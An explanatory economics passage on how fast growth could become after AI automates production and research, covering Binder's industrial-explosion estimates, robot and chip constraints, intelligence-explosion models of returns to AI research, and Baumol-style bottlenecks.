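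Suppose 75 of the first 100 machines build machines and 25 make steel. The 25 produce 1,500 tonnes a year, exactly enough for 75 new machines. Ten of those replace worn-out machines, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.65 a year and doubles in about 13 months. Any other split is slower. If each industry has 50 machines, two-thirds of the steel goes unused and the growth rate is 0.40. If only 10 machines make steel, there is enough steel for only 30 new machines, and the growth rate is 0.20. The von Neumann growth rate of this economy is therefore 0.65.

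With many industries, the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is what production uses up, such as the steel in a machine, and Dx is what replaces worn-out equipment. B lists the equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so gBx is the new equipment required to grow at rate g. In a connected economy, every industry can have positive output at only one value of g, the von Neumann rate.

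### What today's production methods allow

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, solves this equation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts. He uses tables for 398 industries in 2017 and data on how much equipment each industry owns, how fast it wears out and how intensively plants use it. With free labour and current operating hours, the economy could grow at 0.61 a year. If plants ran around the clock as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance, the rate would be 0.85. If they ran for all 168 hours of the week, it would be 1.38. Binder expects a robot economy's growth rate to fall between the last two figures.

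He then adds the cost of replacing workers. A $30,000 robot that works almost continuously does the work of about four people. At $30 an hour, that work is worth $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. For computing, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations per second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could then do the thinking for about 130 workers, at a cost of $3,300 per worker.

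| Cumulative steps in the calculation | Growth rate, emergency running | Growth rate, 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (doubles in 10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction lags | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

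Robots and computing lower growth only slightly because they make up about 2% of the fast-growing economy's output. But in Binder's tables, a tenfold increase in their cost cuts growth at emergency running from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. This contradicts his later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), which says such an increase would not affect growth significantly. Computing could cost even more than ten times as much, since Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If matching a worker took a hundred times as much computing as the central estimate, that computing would cost over $300,000 per worker.

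At these growth rates, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%. Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. Gross world product could therefore grow more slowly than the number of machines.

### Poorer ores and the loss of fossil fuels

As an economy grows, miners have to move to poorer deposits. If an ore contains half as much metal, they must dig twice as much rock, and so need roughly twice as much equipment, per tonne of metal. The average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy with present methods would take about as much copper as people have ever mined. Binder estimates that mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper in an economy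 twice the present size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times the size.

When ore contains less than about 0.1% copper, the copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Most wiring could switch to aluminium before ores became that poor. Iron, which matters most for machinery, is plentiful. The supply of dysprosium, a metal used in strong motor magnets, is harder to expand. In an economy ten times as large, dysprosium mines would need about seven times as much equipment per tonne. Poorer metal ores lower Binder's growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings.

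Oil is a bigger problem. The world has used about 1.6 trillion barrels and can probably recover another 1.5 trillion. Binder estimates that building a second economy's worth of capital would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, so present methods could not produce an economy five times as large. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. At projected 2030 costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar power and four hours of battery storage would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45. With nuclear power it would be 0.50.

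The calculation in the table includes only part of this loss. It doubles the equipment needed for mining and fuel, which lowers growth only to 0.70. The final rates of 0.59 and 0.95 therefore apply to an economy that still burns fossil fuels or has found a cheap replacement. In his later article, Binder says that without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years than one. Even that may be optimistic for solar power, because four hours of storage would not keep factories running all night.

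### Construction lags and consumption

Fixed delays hold back a fast-growing economy more than a slow one, as the dispute over monthly doubling showed. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the effect for a single industry in which new equipment starts working only after a delay L:

g = R e^(−gL)

R is the growth rate without the delay. If L is six months and R is 0.8 per year, the economy grows at 0.59 per year. Doubling R to 1.6 raises growth to 0.98, and increasing R tenfold, from 0.8 to 8, raises growth only to 2.4. More productive equipment adds less and less to growth unless construction also gets faster.

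The rates in the table assume an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders add materials throughout construction, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and a six-month delay means a factory takes about a year to build. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the delay for buildings were two years, growth at emergency running would be 0.48 instead of 0.66, before allowing for depletion.

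People will want to consume some of the output, so Binder uses a standard formula in which growth equals the von Neumann rate minus people's yearly discount rate, all divided by a number that measures how reluctant they are to postpone consumption. The last row of the table corresponds to a discount rate of about 10% and a reluctance of about 1.5. Competition could push saving higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would have about twice its output after two years.

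### The first doubling takes longer

The toy economy grew slowly when too few machines made steel. Today's economy has a similar problem, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to change this.

In the simplest version, investors put a fraction f of present output into a separate automated sector each year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles after

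T = ln(1 + gk/f) / g

years, where k is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output. If f is 13%, about what the US now invests in physical capital, the first doubling takes about five years. If f is only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Starting with 130 times less investment costs only about seven years because seven doublings multiply capital by 128.

A more detailed model follows 71 industries and keeps consumption from falling below today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities take the longest to double, and Binder uses them as a rough measure of the whole economy. With emergency operation and no construction lags, utilities double in 2.4 years. If the average lag is half a year and people save half of output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. If the lag is a year and people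 save 30%, the first takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70% doesn't help, since the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. Tearing down unneeded buildings for materials would speed up growth by a few months at most.

These times are counted from when AI and robots can do every job. They do not include the years firms might need to gain experience with automated factories or persuade investors to build them. But the economy may already have shifted towards machinery by then.

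### Redesigning production for machines

Factories today use methods suited to expensive workers and cheap capital. Machine workers would change which methods are best. In the third part of the series, Binder considers past and present production methods and puts the von Neumann rate at 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

The best-supported gain comes from removing things that only people need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. This raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88. Better management, lighter equipment and methods that use more labour raise it further, to between 1.28 and 1.41. In an economy that doubles every year, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner is a better investment than a machine built to last 30 years, because almost all of that machine's working life falls when the economy is far larger.

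Old production methods could help too. The von Neumann rate of the US economy, calculated as if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947. Firms saved labour by using more machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. An old steel mill with many workers and little equipment could be a better choice once labour is cheap. Combining methods from 1947 to 2017 with the other changes gives a rate of 1.69 to 1.84.

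The faster end of this range requires many favourable assumptions at once. Binder assumes that permits take no time and that construction matches the fastest demonstrated times. The AI model Claude estimated the limits on how light each kind of equipment can be, and these estimates aren't based on measurements. Binder also has not recalculated resource depletion for the new methods.

### From human labour to nanotechnology

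In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example through phones with cameras and microphones. They estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that people who lose office jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

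That estimate looks high. Extra workers also need machines and materials, which take time to produce. Binder finds that the best tenth of factories get at least 50% more from the same inputs than the average factory. But he also finds that AI could probably close only about a third of that gap. By his figures, better management would raise the average factory's productivity by roughly 12%, far short of threefold.

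In the second stage, robots build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. The first uses US manufacturing, which produces about $2.6 trillion of value a year from $5.4 trillion of capital. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which running day and night and better management could shorten to a year or less. The second uses a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories and the time needed to build them raises this estimate to one or two years. Savings on human planning and design then lower it to about one year.

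They are less definite than this suggests, giving an initial doubling time of about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. They also credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, so their rough agreement with Binder does not come from two independent studies.

Growth then accelerates as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They base this on experience curves, which relate a product's cost to how much of it people have made. If each step takes three doublings and the first three last a year each, the next three would last six months each, and so on. After 18 doublings and just under six years, the number of robots would double in less than a week. If each step took five doublings, reaching that speed would take 30 doublings and almost ten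 years, and there would be a billion times as many robots as at the start.

This calculation assumes that factories, mines and power plants improve as quickly as robots do. It also requires much shorter construction lags. Under the equation in the section on construction lags, for the stock of equipment to double every week with a one-month delay, it would have to produce about 700 times its own value each year, and with a six-month delay, more than two billion times.

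The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build a wide range of structures. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes this stage as atomically precise manufacturing. Smaller things are usually faster to build, and an engineer who commented on Binder's third post estimates that a self-reproducing machine shop a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks.

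Davidson and Hadshar also compare self-reproducing machines with living things, and infer that the machines could eventually double in number in days or weeks. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are probably too simple to rebuild a modern economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days under ideal conditions, and rats take about six weeks.

The comparison shows that complex systems can reproduce quickly, but flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made. An industrial economy has to start with ore and sunlight. Some algae live on sunlight and minerals, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that they can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances. Nobody has built a small machine that reproduces as fast as a living cell and makes as wide a range of products as a factory.

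### Chips and unproven robots

Computer chips could slow the first doublings. Many firms can make metal frames and motors, but the most advanced chips require very complex plants and lithography machines. Even once a plant is ready, each batch takes about 90 days to produce. AI companies were already competing for scarce chips in 2026, long before they needed to run hundreds of millions of robots.

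When a reader raised this objection, djbinder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that firms could make up for long lead times by expanding production. But even a small input can stop growth if nothing can replace it. He acknowledges that he has not studied chips in detail and that his model may miss a bottleneck within a larger industry. His reply also applies mainly to an economy already organised for fast growth, whereas the first doublings would have to rely on existing chip plants. Some tasks, though, could use older chips that are easier to make.

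A full-size robot that can do any manual job for $30,000 is still a target. Unitree sells its G1 humanoid for about $13,500, but it is the size of a child. Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. In the first part of his series, Binder puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, while Davidson and Hadshar give a range of $30,000 to $150,000.

Manufacturers had also built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total by May 2025, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Binder's transition model has more than 20 million robots after about four years, which is a 200-fold increase, or almost eight doublings. Epoch AI found that established kinds of robots double in 10 to 16 months, and at that rate the increase would take between six and ten years. Epoch AI also considers production of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030, but only if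 demand surges.

Cheap robot bodies would be of little use without the skill to control them. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but maintaining a steel mill is much harder. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control machines, and that the hardware is already good enough. Remotely operated arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots today. These examples show that machines can do delicate work when controlled well. But in both cases the work justified a high cost, so they are weaker evidence that robots could do ordinary work cheaply.

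In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviews Binder about the series. Vasco Grilo, who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

### Which doubling times need new technology

All of these estimates require AI and robots that can replace workers in mining, manufacturing, construction and power generation. They differ in what else they require.

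| Doubling time | What it needs besides capable AI and robots |
|---|---|
| About 1 to 2 years | Today's production methods, after several years of building up heavy industry |
| 4 to 8 months | Known methods redesigned for machines, lighter equipment and very fast construction |
| 10 days to a month, for energy production only | Thin solar panels and batteries that nobody has yet deployed at scale |
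| Days or weeks, for the whole economy | Far faster manufacturing, perhaps by microscopic machines that do not yet exist |

The one-to-two-year estimate has the best support because it uses measured inputs for a working economy. Even on that estimate, the first doubling would probably come four to seven years after full automation, or later if chips or robots were slow to scale up. Doubling in four to eight months needs no new science, but nobody has run a factory system designed this way. The solar design in the third row, from the fourth part of the series, limits how fast energy production could grow. Robots and chips have longer supply chains and could take longer to double.

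## Growth when AI automates research

A factory takes about a year to build, but a better algorithm can run on every computer in a data centre as soon as someone has tested it. If AI invented better AI, software could start improving faster long before robots were common. It would keep accelerating only if the number of AI researchers grew faster than the difficulty of their work.

### The equation for producing ideas

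Economists usually describe research with an equation from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) E^k

A is the level of technology and E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent k measures the returns to adding researchers, and it is below 1 if people who work at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

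growth of A = E^k / A^b

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows down. If b is 1, they add the same absolute amount to technology every year, so a growth rate of 3% falls to 1.5% by the time technology has doubled. For the growth rate to stay constant, E^k has to rise as fast as A^b, which means that

growth of A = (k/b) × growth of E

The ratio k/b is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. A country can keep raising the share of its people who do research for a long time, but eventually the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population. Kremer's model of premodern growth escapes this limit because better technology feeds more people, and AI could restore that feedback.

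### When AI does the research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens if AI does all the research on AI while the stock of computers stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(k−b). Progress accelerates if k is larger than b, or equivalently if r is above one. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−k) times as long as the one before.

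The following examples set b to 1 and assume that the first doubling takes a year:

| k | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 87% | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 115% | 3.5 years | 20 years |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years, so the model has a mathematical singularity.

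The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but k − b determines how sharply. If r is 1.2 but b is only 0.5, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, rather than 87%.

The case for E rising in proportion to A is clearest when A measures how efficiently an AI system runs. Better software can also produce smarter systems instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that E, the effective number of researchers, still rises in proportion to A, which they call potentially questionable. E might rise faster, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

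Even a loop with r below one could produce a large burst of progress at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. If research effort rises 10,000-fold, with k equal to 0.5 and b equal to 1, progress is 100 times faster at first and falls back to its old pace only after software has become 10,000 times as efficient. If efficiency had been growing 2.5-fold a year, this 10,000-fold gain would take about two years instead of ten. This assumes that the AI researchers never run short of anything else, such as computing power for experiments.

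### Estimates of the returns to research

For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 means each doubling of cumulative research raises technology by only 25%. Estimates for software are much higher. Karthik Tadepalli compares several in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and adds his own. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil and colleagues, 2024) studied chess programs. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used computer vision. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covered vision, language models and a third area of AI.

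| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but only the range for language models excludes values below it.

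The estimates are so uncertain partly because researchers disagree about how fast software has been improving. When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli divides 0.92 a year by 0.86, the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that efficiency triples every year, a continuous rate of 1.10. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, a rate of 1.85. With the same growth in staff, these three rates would give an r of 1.1, 1.3 or 2.1. Some of the gap may come from what is measured, since Tadepalli is mainly interested in the efficiency of running a model and the others in the efficiency of training one.

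Research effort is hard to measure too. Ho and Whitfill count the people who publish papers in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped.

To show what such estimates imply, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central values, which gives k = 1.40 and b = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about 17 months, and the equation reaches infinity two months later.

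A k of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the gain below twofold. Tadepalli's model rules out a k above 1. If k were 1 and r stayed the same, a tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

### Whether experiments limit the loop

AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and that experiments took most of the rest. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more computers, most of the researchers might be waiting to run experiments.

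More efficient algorithms let researchers run more useful experiments only if those experiments can stay small. If software becomes ten times as efficient, the same computers can run ten times as many experiments of a given size. But they can also train a leading model that is effectively ten times as large. If a useful experiment has to be, say, 1% of the size of the leading model, it also grows tenfold, and the computers can run no more of them than before.

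Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers can replace computing from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of the two, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that much, because researchers already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, but some methods work only at large scale.

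Choosing better experiments would also let researchers get more from the same computing. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This win rate doesn't measure how much computing the better decisions would save. Chan and colleagues mention other ways around the computing limit, such as algorithmic progress that needs no experiments and methods that depend less on computing.

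Past progress in software may have depended on a growing stock of computers. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds that algorithms for the largest models improved about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold for small ones. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps far more at large scale. If the stock of computers stopped growing, new algorithms of this kind would help little, and r would be lower than the historical data suggest.

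Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that companies expected to have more computing every year and so had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed amount. They might find such algorithms if they tried. Both explanations fit the record equally well, so we can't tell from it how a loop with fixed computing would behave.

### Feedback between research sectors

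Software is only one of the technologies that AI depends on. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which progress in one speeds up research in others. Better chips, for example, can run more AI researchers, who then improve both chips and software. They call this technological feedback. In economic feedback, higher output pays for more research, including more computers to do it. In their model, growth becomes explosive, which they define as output reaching infinity in finite time, if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

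To test for this, they list everything that accumulates, such as software, chip technology and the stock of chips. For each item, they take the percentage by which additions to it rise when there is 1% more of each item on the list, itself included. These numbers form a matrix, and growth accelerates if its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole set reinforces itself, is above one. If software is the only item, the matrix has the single entry 1 + k − b, and the condition is again that r exceeds one.

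A simplified version with two research sectors shows how the loops add up. Suppose that 1% more AI researchers raise research effort by f₁% in software and f₂% in chip design, and that the number of human researchers is fixed. The number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency, chip performance and the number of chips. If 1% more AI workers also raise output by v%, and the stock of chips grows in step with output, progress accelerates when

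f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + v > 1

In a made-up example, AI does all software research, where r is 0.7, so software contributes 0.7. In chip design r is 4, but f is only 5%, which adds 0.2. If v is 0.15, the total is 1.05, and growth accelerates even though no single loop is strong enough on its own. Removing any one of the three would bring the total below 1, and growth would not accelerate.

This is why a little automation outside software can matter so much. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. The six years start only once that automation is in place, and no company has yet automated all of its software research. The forecast also depends on the returns to research, which could be above or below one, judging by the estimates for software.

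Research tasks that AI can't do would slow the loop, but Davidson and colleagues find that they don't stop it if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's model shows why. Suppose AI could do a fraction α of research tasks in unlimited amounts. The most research that a given number of people could then produce, relative to working alone, is

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, automating 80% of tasks allows at most 62 times as much research, and automating 90% allows 366 times as much. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, the limits are only 5 and 10. In both cases the limit keeps rising as people's share of the tasks shrinks.

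Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds don't independently support the model, because they draw on work by Halperin and Houlden, who co-authored it. The two chip loops have the best odds but are also the slowest, since new chips take years to design and build.

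### How strong the loop is now

While people still do much of the research, E rises by less than A. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much more productive researchers become as AI improves. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which means effort must rise by about 15% per point.

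The actual figure is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is probably too high, but even if it is right, productivity rose by only 9% with each point.

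But the threshold depends on r. If r is 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would be 8% and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. Their estimate counts only people as research effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing, so combining the two gives only a rough result. Still, the margin is too narrow to rule out that the loop is already self-sustaining, especially as each new model seems to help researchers more than the last.

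Anthropic has published the most detailed measure of how much research AI does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026) divides the company's research and development into 378 kinds of task and weights them by staff time. Anthropic's own models rated Claude as leading 26% of this work in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. People still supervised it at a high level. If this 26% is α in Tadepalli's formula, unlimited AI labour on those tasks would multiply research output by at most 2.2, or by 1.35 if tasks can't substitute for each other. The total effect could be larger, because engineers also use AI in the rest of their work.

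*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that by mid-August the company's coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday. This measures how much AI labour OpenAI uses, which may be very different from how much useful research it gets.

Some evidence also suggests that results are coming faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tracks how long a skilled person takes to do the software and research tasks that leading models complete half the time. Tadepalli reports that this task length doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days since 2023. A strengthening loop would cause this speedup, but the faster period includes 2023 and 2024, when AI probably gave researchers little help. More computing also contributed. Better algorithms account for only 46% of the growth in task length, by the estimate Tadepalli uses.

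It is less clear whether such progress could continue without more computers. For that to happen in Tadepalli's model, AI has to both learn more research tasks and get cheaper to run. If it only learned new tasks, companies would have to spread the same computers over more and more work, and if it only got cheaper, the tasks still left to humans would hold back research. He estimates the returns at 3.45 for learning new tasks and 1.07 for getting cheaper, and both have to be above one. When he allows for uncertainty in the data, both returns are above one in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, and including it could lower the figure.

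Better data on the cost of running AI would resolve 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations, more than better data on everything else combined. AI companies have this data but have not published it.

### Delays and warning signs

The basic equation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one cycle of improvement takes. He shows that a singularity is possible only if this time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, AI may still improve faster than any exponential, but its capability stays finite at every date.

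Li and colleagues find the same for a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it. When r is above one, the total number of doublings eventually grows by a factor of r in each delay period. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, AI that has already doubled ten times would double about four more times in the next three months, and about five times in the three months after that. A delay keeps progress from becoming infinite, but progress can still be extremely fast. Companies can also shorten the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

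An acceleration might be hard to recognise at first. Li and colleagues assume that improvements arrive at random and calculate how many an observer would need to see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. Their formula gives about 29 improvements for an error rate of 5%, using Chan and colleagues' values for k and b and improvements of 10% each. By then, software would be about 15 times as efficient, and roughly two-thirds of the time to the singularity would have passed. A real observer would need longer, because the calculation assumes that the observer sees every improvement and knows in advance how strong the acceleration would be.

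### Why faster AI progress need not raise GDP growth much

The A in these models is the quality of AI software, which is only one part of the technology that determines GDP. In Hanson's 2001 model, ordinary computers have an exponent of 0.02 in production. If better software made them a thousand times as productive and then stopped improving, output would rise by 15% before any extra investment. Once machines can do people's jobs, the exponent is 0.27, and the same improvement would make output more than six times as large. Both changes raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate, and the size of the gain depends on how much of the economy's work AI can do.

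AI may also improve mainly at the work that improves AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. A program can check within minutes whether new code runs faster, so AI can learn to code from millions of attempts, but it can't learn to run a hospital this way. AI could therefore advance very quickly in programming and mathematics while the rest of the economy changed little. But AI researchers might discover methods that let AI learn other work from far fewer examples, and progress would then spread to the rest of the economy.

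Other sciences have different limits. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks hold the field back. A thousandfold increase in AI labour might transform software design but do much less for cancer treatment, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond.

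Even if AI did all research in every field, growth might not accelerate for long. As in Davidson's calculation, each 1% improvement in technology has to lead to about 3% more research input to keep progress at the same rate. If people still do the work in production, each 1% improvement would fund only about 1.5% more AI researchers, so long-run growth would still depend on population growth. If the population grew by 1% a year, technology would grow by 0.62% a year, compared with 0.32% if people did the research.

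An earlier study of more limited automation gives a similar increase. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) estimates that if research in general relied on computing as heavily as deep learning does, US productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the previous 70 years. Permanently doubling the growth rate would be historic, but growth would still be far below 30% a year.

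Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research would speed up a transformation of growth but, unlike automating production, may not cause one by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues point out, however, that economic feedback can work within a single AI company, without waiting for GDP to rise. The company's revenue pays for chips, which it uses to improve its models and bring in more revenue. Revenue at leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, and investors have given them even more to spend. These companies are still small relative to the world economy, so AI could accelerate for some time before the change was visible in GDP.

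## Tasks that stay slow and hold back total output

AI could improve very quickly and still leave the economy growing slowly if some necessary work stayed slow. Economists call such work a bottleneck or a weak link. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' growth forecasts to weak links. Economists treat these as a serious constraint on growth, so their models show AI adding only a few per cent to output by 2040.

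### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that the sectors where productivity rises fastest often shrink as a share of the economy. Agriculture is the clearest case. It produces far more per worker than it used to, but its share of GDP has fallen towards zero.

Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on care for children and the elderly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two. Factories then become ten times as productive, while care doesn't improve. Goods now cost a tenth as much relative to care, but people buy only about three times as many relative to care, so the share of spending on goods falls from 50% to 24%. Another tenfold improvement in factories reduces it to 9%. Care gets more expensive because nurseries and care homes have to match the rising wages in factories, which is why Baumol's effect is known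 as the cost disease.

The shift in spending away from factory goods also slows growth, because overall productivity growth is an average across sectors, weighted by spending. If factory productivity grows by 10% a year throughout, the average is 5% at first, 2.4% after the first tenfold improvement and 0.9% after the second. With an elasticity of 2, spending would shift toward goods instead, and growth would speed up. After the first tenfold improvement, goods would account for 91% of spending, and average growth would be about 9%.

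As computers got cheaper, their share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). The fall suggests an elasticity of substitution below one, at least for computers that people operate. Computers that replace workers would take on new tasks as well as getting cheaper, so their share could rise.

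### How much output rises when machines take over some tasks

Conversable Economist illustrates weak links with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. The quality of the other parts made no difference. To turn this idea into a growth model, economists divide production into many tasks and combine them with the same kind of formula that earlier combined machines and workers:

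Y = [average of X^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

X is the output of each task and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and total output Y is the harmonic mean of the task outputs. A car's average speed over stretches of equal length is also a harmonic mean. If the car could cross half of the route instantly, its average speed would only double. Likewise, if half of all tasks become free and unlimited, output only doubles.

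If the workers who used to do those tasks move to the others, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and output doubles again to four times its original level. In general, if a share s of tasks becomes free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) when workers stay where they are. When they move, as in Tadepalli's model of research, the factor is (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)).

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers move |
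|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 720 |

These gains raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. When machines do 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts, output grows only as fast as the number and productivity of the people who do the other 10%. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at a given task by just 0.5% a year. If σ is 0.5, automating another 9% of tasks would raise output another hundredfold, as much as automating the first 90%, but growth would then return to its slow pace.

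If machines do 100% of tasks, output has no ceiling. It then depends on the number of machines, which the economy can increase by investing, as in the AK model.

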